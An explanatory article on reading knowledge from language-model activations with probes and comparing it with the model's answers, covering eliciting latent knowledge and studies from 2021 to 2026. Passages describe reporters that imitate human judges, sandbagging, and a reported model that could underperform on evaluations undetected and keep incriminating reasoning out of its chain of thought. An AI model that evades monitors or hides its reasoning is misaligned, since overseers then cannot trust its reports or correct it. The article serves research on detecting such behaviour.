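# Reading knowledge from a language model's activations and checking it against what the model says

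## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which can carry information that never appears in its answer. For example, a model may answer "yes" to a question while a simple statistical test on its activations indicates "no". Researchers study what information the activations contain, how far it agrees with the model's answers, and whether it affects those answers.

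"Know" is used loosely here, since there is no settled theory of what it would take for a network to know something. Most experiments don't need one because they test something narrower, such as whether a researcher can recover the right answer from the activations when the model has given the wrong one.

### From text to activations to a word

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of one layer as two additions. In simplified notation:

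h_mid = h_old + Attn(h_old)

h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Here h is the list of numbers at each position in the text. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions, so the numbers at the word "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Both steps add to the list rather than overwrite it, so the activation after any layer equals the starting list plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added up to that point. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds to the stream can therefore stay there for many layers, whether or not any later layer uses it.

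After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a large table called the unembedding matrix. This gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the token YES has a logit of 2 and NO has a logit of 1, and we ignore all other tokens, the probability of YES is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Adding ten to both logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits, called the logit margin, which is 1 here. The software around the model then picks either the most likely token or a random one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

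A printed "YES" therefore reveals very little about the computation that produced it. It looks the same whether the margin was 0.1 or 10, and it does not show what the residual stream held halfway through the layers.

### Reading an activation with a probe

The most common tool for looking into the stream is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. A linear probe has the form

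p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the activation at one layer and one position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number that shifts the result. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. With an activation of only two numbers, say h = (2, −1), and with w = (0.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p comes out at 0.82. Seen geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

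To train a linear probe, a researcher takes items with known labels, such as statements marked true or false, runs each through the model and saves the activation at a chosen layer. An optimisation routine then adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe should be judged on items not used in the fitting, because a linear probe with thousands of adjustable weights and only a few hundred training examples can usually separate those examples perfectly by luck.

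In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fitted a separate probe at every layer, using 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items where their datasets were large enough. Early layers gave little signal, and probes on middle layers generalized to new conditions better than probes on late layers. Besides the standard fitting procedure, they tried a simple method that sets w to the average activation of the true items minus that of the false items. They also tried unsupervised probes, which look for a truth-like direction without labels.

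Studies usually report how well a probe does as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four true–false pairs, only the pair with 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe scores negative items above positive ones more often than not.

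AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but the probe's accuracy does. The probe would classify two of the four statements correctly with a cut-off at 0.5, and three with a cut-off at 0.3. As Mallen and colleagues note, AUROC also doesn't change under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, so halving all four scores leaves it at 0.75. This is convenient for comparing probes, but a high AUROC is not evidence that a probe is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the items it scores 0.9 are true.

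### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, provides a theoretical basis for probing for what a model leaves unsaid. It describes an AI system that controls a vault built to protect a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor that takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose forecast footage looks good to a human judge. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and some look good only because they end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera.

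A predictor that correctly forecasts the picture from a doctored camera has to account for the doctoring somewhere in its computation. The human judge can't detect the doctoring from the footage, so it is unclear how anyone could train the system to report it.

An obvious remedy is to add a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers can train it on easy cases, where people can check the answers, and hope it keeps answering honestly in hard ones. They point out that this training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that representation and answers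 from its location. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

The footage fools nobody in the training cases, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. Their answers differ only when the footage deceives people, which is the one situation where a reporter is needed. If the human labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits the training data better than the translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

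The 2021 report leaves open which reporter training would actually find. It seeks a method that works in the worst case, so the possibility of a human simulator is enough to rule out the simple remedy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this concern as a theorem. It calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model of the world. An AI with poor information can thus be honest and wrong. The paper uses "latent" to mean hidden from whoever asks the questions, though not necessarily from the AI.

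Friedl and colleagues prove that training can produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest system. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided that it would make some in other situations and that the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that a system can learn, then every system that is fully capable by the training objective is a simulator. In their code review example, a human engineer's labels can all be correct on ordinary code, yet the system could have learned either to predict bugs or to predict what the engineer would flag.

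The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. In practice, training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others that fit the data equally well, though nobody can guarantee that this bias favours honesty. The proof also assumes that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so it does not address a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues thought central.

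The theorem rules out certainty from feedback on behaviour alone, which is a reason to look inside the model. But looking inside does not remove the ambiguity. A researcher who fits a probe on questions that people can check may get a direction that tracks the truth, what people believe, or what the model is about to output. Mallen and colleagues make the last point about their own training data. Researchers can find out which of the three a probe tracks by testing it on items where they differ.

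### Decodable, expressed, used

Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In their addition task, a model given a Bob prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should accept 21 + 14 = 45 and reject 21 + 14 = 35. They then applied probes fitted only on Alice prompts to Bob prompts. The probes still indicated the correct answer while the models gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those the probe was trained on.

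Saying that these models "knew" the right answer could mean three different things. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The model expresses it if it appears in the output, and uses it if changing it inside the activations would change the output. The experiment supports the claim that the correct answers are decodable, and shows that the models do not express them in Bob prompts. It does not establish whether the models use them.

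A probe could have the same AUROC on two tasks even if the model uses the correct answer in only one of them. In the addition task, a model more or less has to work out the true sum and then raise the first digit to get Bob's answer, so it probably uses the correct sum to produce the wrong one. Another task asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second one, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". A model could give Bob's answer without ever judging the implication. If a probe still finds the correct judgement, it may have found information in the residual stream that has no effect on the model's answer.

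Barez and colleagues describe this kind of leftover information in their survey and warn against drawing causal conclusions from a probe's accuracy. They also caution that a probe may fail because it is too weak to extract information that is present. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing it from the activations and observing the output. An unchanged output does not prove that the model wasn't using the information, since the model may hold a second copy or reach the same result by another route. Whether the model uses the information matters little to someone who only wants to detect false outputs. Decodable information is enough for that, provided that the detector also works on cases nobody has labelled.

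Knowledge, in the sense of knowing which answer is right, also differs from capability, the ability to do a task. If a probe separates buggy programs from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.95, that is good evidence that the activations distinguish the two kinds of program, but almost no evidence that the model could repair the bug. The vault's predictor is the reverse case, because we can observe its skill at forecasting footage but not what it has worked out about the diamond. Evaluators who worry about hidden capability, for instance because a model may be sandbagging (performing below its real ability on a test), need to get the model to perform the task as well as it can, through better prompts or further training. The problem with further training is that it can teach a skill as well as uncover one.

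### Why evaluators want this now

Until recently, evaluators could rely on a model's written reasoning, which is easier to read than its activations. Many current models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or a second model can search it for signs of planned misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

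OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, but still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

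The network's design may add to the difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers repeatedly before it outputs a word. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the longer trend by studying how well models reason without written steps and how far they can control what their written steps contain. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect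 models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up. They note that developers could also monitor models' actions and activations.

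## Comparing what the activations favour with what the model answers

The simplest way to look for knowledge that a model leaves unsaid is an agreement test. A researcher puts the same questions to a probe and to the model, and compares the two sets of answers question by question. Suppose the results on 100 yes/no questions look like this:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 60 | 15 |
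| Probe wrong | 10 | 15 |

The probe is right on 75 questions and the output on 70. This difference doesn't show that the activations hold knowledge that never reaches the answer. The output is wrong on the 30 questions in the right-hand column, and the probe gets 15 of those right, as many as guessing would get on average.

The table could arise without any hidden knowledge. Suppose that the probe and the output are both right on 45 questions whose answers the model has learned, and that each guesses independently on the other 55. Those 55 questions would split about evenly among the four cells, giving about 59 questions on which both are right and 14 in each of the other cells, which is close to the table above. The probe's lead comes entirely from the 25 questions on which the two disagree, where the probe is right on 15 and the output on 10. A fair coin tossed 25 times gives 15 or more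 heads about one time in five.

If the probe had been right on 27 of the 30 errors and had still agreed with most of the correct outputs, guessing could not explain the result. Both columns matter, because a probe that always gave the opposite of the output would correct all 30 errors but get the other 70 questions wrong. Readers cannot check either column if a study reports only the two accuracies, 75 and 70.

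The probe and the model also need a comparable chance to learn the task. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify requests to an AI assistant by whether they need outside information, whether they need calculation or other processing, and whether they change anything in the world, as booking a flight does. On four open-weight models, the probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. The models themselves did substantially worse when asked to classify the requests in words.

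But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw four examples in a prompt. Some labels also follow conventions that a model would have trouble guessing, such as counting "find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user may go on to book one. The activations do encode the distinctions, since the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points on 220 requests with misleading wording. The gap between the probes and the models is harder to interpret, because it may show only that four examples are too few to teach the labels.

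### Probes that spot wrong answers

Most questions people ask a language model are not yes/no questions, so researchers often train a probe to predict instead whether the answer the model has just given is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. They let the models answer freely, in full sentences, and found that the probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the signal is strongest at "Hartford". Earlier studies had usually read the last token of the answer or the last token of the question.

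The results below are AUROCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. The first column of numbers gives the best of several scores computed without a probe, such as the lowest token probability in the answer.

| Model and task | Best score from the output | Probe at the last token | Probe at the answer itself |
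|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer tokens scores highest in every row, but its lead varies widely. The lead is 0.04 on Llama's trivia answers and around 0.3 on WinoBias for both models. A probe at the last token, the usual position, does worse than the output scores in two of the six rows.

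These probes do not transfer well between tasks. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task works on another only if both require similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise it does no better than the output scores. They conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Another possible explanation is that each probe partly learns what errors look like in its own dataset.

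A high AUROC on this task is also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. Detecting that an answer is wrong gives the right answer to a yes/no question, but it rules out only one author for "Who wrote this book?" The probe may also be using features of the question rather than the answer. On Mistral's trivia questions, a probe at the end of the question already reaches 0.76, before the model has written a word of its answer. That probe must be picking up something about the question, perhaps that the topic is obscure.

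### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this problem by comparing different answers to the same question. They collect a list of candidate answers and check whether a score puts the right ones above the wrong ones. Their measure, K, is defined for one question as

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

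K resembles an AUROC computed within a single question. A probe that detects only how difficult the question is gives all the candidate answers similar scores, so detecting difficulty does not raise K. The full definition also averages K over phrasings of the question, though the experiments used one phrasing per question.

Take the question "Which company launched the Walkman?", with two correct candidates, three wrong ones and some invented scores:

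| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Sony Corporation | yes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Panasonic | no | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Philips | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Aiwa | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong candidates make six pairs. Output probability ranks "Sony" above "Philips" and "Aiwa", but "Sony Corporation" above only "Aiwa", so K is 3/6, or 0.5. The probe ranks "Sony" above all three wrong candidates and "Sony Corporation" above two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. If the probe scored "Panasonic" below 0.70, K would be 1, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as perfect knowledge of the fact.

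They call scores computed from a model's activations internal and those computed from its output probabilities external. They say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out noise.

To test for it, the researchers put about 1,700 questions to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, because these are hard to guess and usually have one right answer. Each model answered every question once by choosing the most likely token at each step, then 1,000 more times by random sampling. Another language model marked the answers against a reference answer. On 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, and the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

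The internal score was the output of a linear probe that read the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe was trained on separate questions that the model could answer, each time pairing the model's correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct.

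The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every type of fact. Its lead over the best external score averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so if the best external score had an average K of 0.50, a 40% lead would put the probe at 0.70.

On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which included only questions where no attempt gave a correct answer in any wording and the true answer's generation probability was below 1%.

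One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.01 and "Volvo Buses" practically zero. The probe put "Volvo Buses" first with 0.47 and "Volvo" second with 0.08, just ahead of "BMW Group" with 0.07. K depends only on the order of the scores, so the probe gets a perfect 8/8 and the output probability gets 3/8. With only four wrong candidates, random scores would put both correct names on top one time in 15. Chance could therefore explain some of the perfect scores on single questions, but not the average gaps, which were all statistically significant.

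Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve the answers. Averaged over the three models, picking the candidate with the highest probe score out of 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Picking the most probable sample, which needs no probe, gave 22.3%. When the candidates always included the correct answer, the one with the highest probe score was right 32.0% of the time.

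The accuracy gains from selecting answers by probe don't follow the size of the gap in K. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only 4%, while Llama had the smallest and gained 15%. K rises with good ordering anywhere in the list, but a user benefits only if the right answer comes first.

Adding the true answer by hand leaves two questions open. The first is whether the activations contained any trace of "Volvo Buses" while the model was writing "BMW". There may have been none, because the probe reads activations computed after the model is shown the answer, so the test measures only whether the model recognizes it. The second is whether the probe favours the added answers because of their form. They come from a database and are always correct, while all the wrong candidates come from the model, so a difference in form might affect the result. This is less likely because the probe saw no added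 answers in training, but adding some wrong answers from the same database would have been a better safeguard.

The test is also weaker than the definition, which requires the probe to beat every possible external score, because the study tried only three. The probe was trained on about 2,000 questions, while the external scores were used without any fitting. An external score fitted on the same questions might have come closer to the probe's performance. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most such hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. The next section discusses this claim.

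### Facts that appeared once in training

If a model gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to retrieve the fact, or the fact may never have been in its training data. For most models, nobody outside the developer can check which. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the OLMo 2 family of models for the names of people, places and other entities. They then compared multiple-choice questions about common entities with questions about entities whose names appear exactly once.

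The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, correctly answered 87% of the questions about common entities but only 54% of the questions about rare ones, where guessing would give 25%. A linear probe trained to separate correct from incorrect answers scored 82% on the common questions and 84% on the rare ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rare facts that it fails to express. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 68% of the rare questions correctly while the probe's score stayed at 84%, so they report that the gap narrows with scale.

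The 84% measures how well a probe tells correct from incorrect, while the 54% measures how often the model picks the right option out of four, so the difference between them doesn't show how much more the model knows than it says. On common entities, the largest model answered 92% correctly while the probe scored 72%, and the same subtraction would imply that the model says more than it knows. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales are not comparable and rely on ranks instead. Among the 24 combinations of model size, prompt and type of entity, the smallest model's results on rare entities ranked 9th by probe score and 23rd by accuracy. This is evidence that rare facts reduce the probe's performance less than the accuracy of the model's answers, but it doesn't give the size of any gap in knowledge.

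Prompting alone recovered some of the missing knowledge. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy on rare entities from 54% to 63%. A single plain prompt can therefore understate what a model is able to express, and an agreement test that uses one will then overestimate the gap between the model's activations and its answers.

The more useful comparison is with events after the training data ended, where the probe's score fell to between 61% and 64% for the smallest model and to about 51% for the largest. A probe that only recognized plausible wording should have kept more of its accuracy, so the drop suggests that the probe depends on what the model learned. The test is not quite clean, because the researchers kept only recent questions that all three model sizes had repeatedly failed in open-ended form. Their search also looked for exact names, so a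 fact about a "once-seen" entity could appear elsewhere in the data under another name.

Prompting the model to judge its own answers gave a similar pattern. The largest model's judgements were right on 84% of questions drawn from academic texts in its training data, but on only 53% to 55% of questions about recent events, where guessing would score 50%.

### Separate probes for the problem and the verdict

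The studies described so far train a probe on the truth and compare its predictions with the model's output. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, added a second probe trained on the output. They used 313 solvable mathematical problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by deleting necessary information or inserting a contradiction. Models often produce an answer to such variants anyway. In one variant, the task is to count the licence plates that start with two different letters, but the two letters must also be the same. Llama-3.1-8B calculated an answer of 1,170.

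Each of seven models had two probes that read activations from its response. The "knowledge" probe learned to predict whether the problem was really solvable, and the "verbalization" probe learned to predict whether the model treated it as solvable. On the licence plates, the knowledge probe leaned towards unsolvable and the verbalization probe leaned strongly towards solvable. Across the models, AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probes and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalization probes.

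Xiros and colleagues then compared the directions of the two probes. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, and here it ranged from 0.26 to 0.65. The researchers take this as evidence that models represent the state of the problem separately from what they will say about it. But the directions overlap, and they would differ somewhat even if a model held only one representation, because the two probes learned from different labels.

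They also tested a prompt that told the models the problem was very likely unsolvable. On unsolvable problems, this changed the verbalization probe's verdict far more often than the knowledge probe's. For Gemma-4-31B, the verbalization probe's verdict alone changed in 55% of cases, and the knowledge probe's alone in 8%. They conclude that the prompt alters what the model says but has little effect on its assessment of whether the problem is solvable. This may well be true, but the method favours that result because they trained both probes on responses to all the prompts together. A problem's solvability is the same under every prompt, so the training rewards the knowledge probe for ignoring the prompt. The verbalization labels change with the prompt, so a probe trained on them has to respond to it.

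They tested whether the directions affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. In Qwen3-4B, steering towards "unsolvable" made the model give up on 60% to 80% of problems it should have solved, compared with 1% without steering. When they steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, the model rarely gave up on solvable problems and declined more of the unsolvable ones.

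This restricted version works, but it doesn't show that the model uses its own knowledge of solvability. The researchers' probe determines when the intervention is applied, so information about which problems are unsolvable reaches the output through the probe. An intervention that simply made the model refuse might work as well if the same probe triggered it.

Qwen3-30B behaved much like the smaller Qwen model. In Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted the activations along the intended directions, but no steering strength measurably changed how often the models declined problems. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the directions are present in these two models but do not determine whether the model declines.

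### Answers that a probe can read before the model states them

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, so an agreement test can also measure timing. The probe may predict the model's final answer long before the model writes it. For this test, researchers usually train the probe to predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations up to the cut. In "forced answering", they interrupted the model and made it choose an option immediately. A monitor, another language model, read the text up to the cut and reported which answer the reasoning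 model had settled on, if any.

A linear probe that reads a single position did little better than guessing, because information about the answer is spread unevenly over a long text and any one token may contain none of it. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which combines the positions using learned weights.

The results depended on how hard the questions were. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the monitor could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer was nearly unpredictable at first, and all three methods improved together as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417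 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text revealed the answer later than its activations did.

Reasoning is called "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one case, the probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

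"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this. A person who is fairly sure of an answer can still have good reason to check it, even if most checks change nothing. In another of their examples, about the Python programming language, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option before the model took into account that the question specified Python 3 and switched to a different option. The text after the 90% point would have seemed performative to someone who hadn't read it, but it changed the answer.

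On average, though, stopping early reduces accuracy only slightly. When the researchers ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the probe's answers kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. The model also backtracked or reconsidered about half as often in responses where the probe was confident throughout, so doubt in the text tended to accompany real uncertainty. However, the researchers found no consistent order in which the probe's reading and the text shifted.

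Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the same kind of delay more exactly on a much simpler task. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. It filled in a five-line template that ended in "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, the researchers calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model would continue with one verdict or the other. This is a logit margin for whole answers instead of single tokens. They date the model's commitment to the first point at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, and never switches sides afterwards.

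In this task and three variations of it, commitment came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict on average, in responses of about 40 to 50 tokens. A repeat with tighter control over the format gave leads of only 3.5 to 13.7 tokens. The 3.5-token lead is not very impressive, because the template's fourth line states whether the sum is even or odd, which tells a reader the verdict before the model writes it. The distance from "even" on that line to "yes" on the fifth is roughly three or four tokens.

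The measure tracks the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. In a variation that asked which of two sums was larger, the model got ten of 64 questions wrong, and in eight of those it had committed to its wrong answer well before stating it.

Commitment is also easier to detect afterwards than as it happens. A simple rule that stopped once δ had been large and stable for three tokens predicted the eventual verdict on the basic task only 52% of the time, because early preferences often reversed. Rules tuned on other runs were right 89% to 100% of the time in the stricter experiment. Early detection is therefore possible, but a large δ alone is not enough.

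A linear readout of the activations predicted δ with correlations around 0.95 when the prompt stayed the same, but the correlation fell to about 0.4 when the wording changed. Steering along such a direction had little effect. At the highest strength, it moved δ by 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6, and changed none of the final answers.

Zhang and colleagues found the early preference without a probe, since δ comes entirely from the model's output probabilities. Interrupting DeepSeek-R1 and forcing it to answer also recovered its early answers on the easier questions. The answers were missing from the written reasoning, but anyone who could query the model at that point could have got them without reading its activations.

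## How much of the gap already shows in the output probabilities

When a probe does better than a model's answers, the information missing from the answers may still be present in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli measured how much of it is. In their main experiment, most of the information was in the probabilities and was lost only when the software turned them into a single word.

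### A model that always answers YES

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, received a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. The 1,200 questions came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Half of the conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. In 527 of these 600 cases, the edit turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. In 27 cases, it swapped items between two clauses. For example, "the application builds successfully" became "the module builds successfully", and the other clause changed to match.

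The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations from 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every structure. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. On 73 invalid conclusions made of essentially the same words as the valid ones, it still reached 0.897.

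They also calculated the logit margin of YES over NO, which takes no training and had an AUROC of 0.887. This means the margin was larger for the valid conclusion in about 89% of valid–invalid pairs, even though the model's answers never distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones.

### How an offset hides a good ranking

If the software can choose only between YES and NO and always picks the more probable one, the sign of the margin determines the answer, because the more probable token is the one with the higher logit. The margin is

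m = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

where h is the activation after the last layer and w_YES and w_NO are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. This has the same form as a linear probe, but with a direction fixed by the model's own weights and a threshold fixed at zero. A trained probe can choose a better direction, a better threshold and an earlier layer.

With the threshold fixed at zero, a good ranking can still give bad answers, as in these five invented margins:

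| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| B | yes | 3.2 | YES | YES |
| C | no | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| D | no | 2.5 | YES | NO |
| E | no | 2.1 | YES | NO |

With the threshold at zero, the model answers YES every time and gets two of the five right. Raising the threshold to 3.0 increases this to four. No threshold gets all five right, because C is invalid but has a higher margin than B, which is valid.

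The invented margins have a mean of 3.02 and a standard deviation of 0.64, so the mean is 4.7 standard deviations above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, the mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and all 1,200 margins were positive. Margins were mostly higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but none came close to the point where the answer would have changed to NO.

### Moving the threshold

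Villuri and colleagues again held out each of the 30 structures in turn, fitting a single new threshold on the other 29 and applying it to the one held out. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The fitted threshold was a margin of about 2.93, which means accepting YES only when it has at least about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO.

Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81%, without any labels. This worked because the researchers knew that half of the conclusions were valid. If 90 out of 100 conclusions were valid, the same rule would still reject 50, at least 40 of them wrongly.

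Some commercial services let users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token, so a user may be able to move the threshold without seeing any logits. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this setting to test whether a model's probability for an answer is above a chosen level, even if the service returns only the answer. Asking the same question with different constants would narrow down the margin.

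Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. With four examples, the model's accuracy rose to 81.9%, and the mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUROC of the margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, which suggests that the examples mostly corrected the offset and taught the model little logic. They also changed the order of the questions by margin, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79 rather than 1. Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins reached that accuracy, so the written reasoning probably added some computation.

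The offset also depends on the wording of the prompt. In tests of five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew. The rank correlation across 90 combinations was −0.93, and accuracy was at chance once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations. The margin's AUROC varied much less. A model can therefore score 50% on a yes/no test under one wording and over 90% under another, even though it ranks the questions almost equally well under both.

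### Label bias in earlier work

Research on prompting had described this kind of offset years earlier. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-3 with prompts that contained a few labelled examples. When the model classified texts as positive or negative, reordering the same four examples could change its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

GPT-3 favoured labels that occurred often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. When sorting texts into 14 topics that were equally frequent in the test data, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

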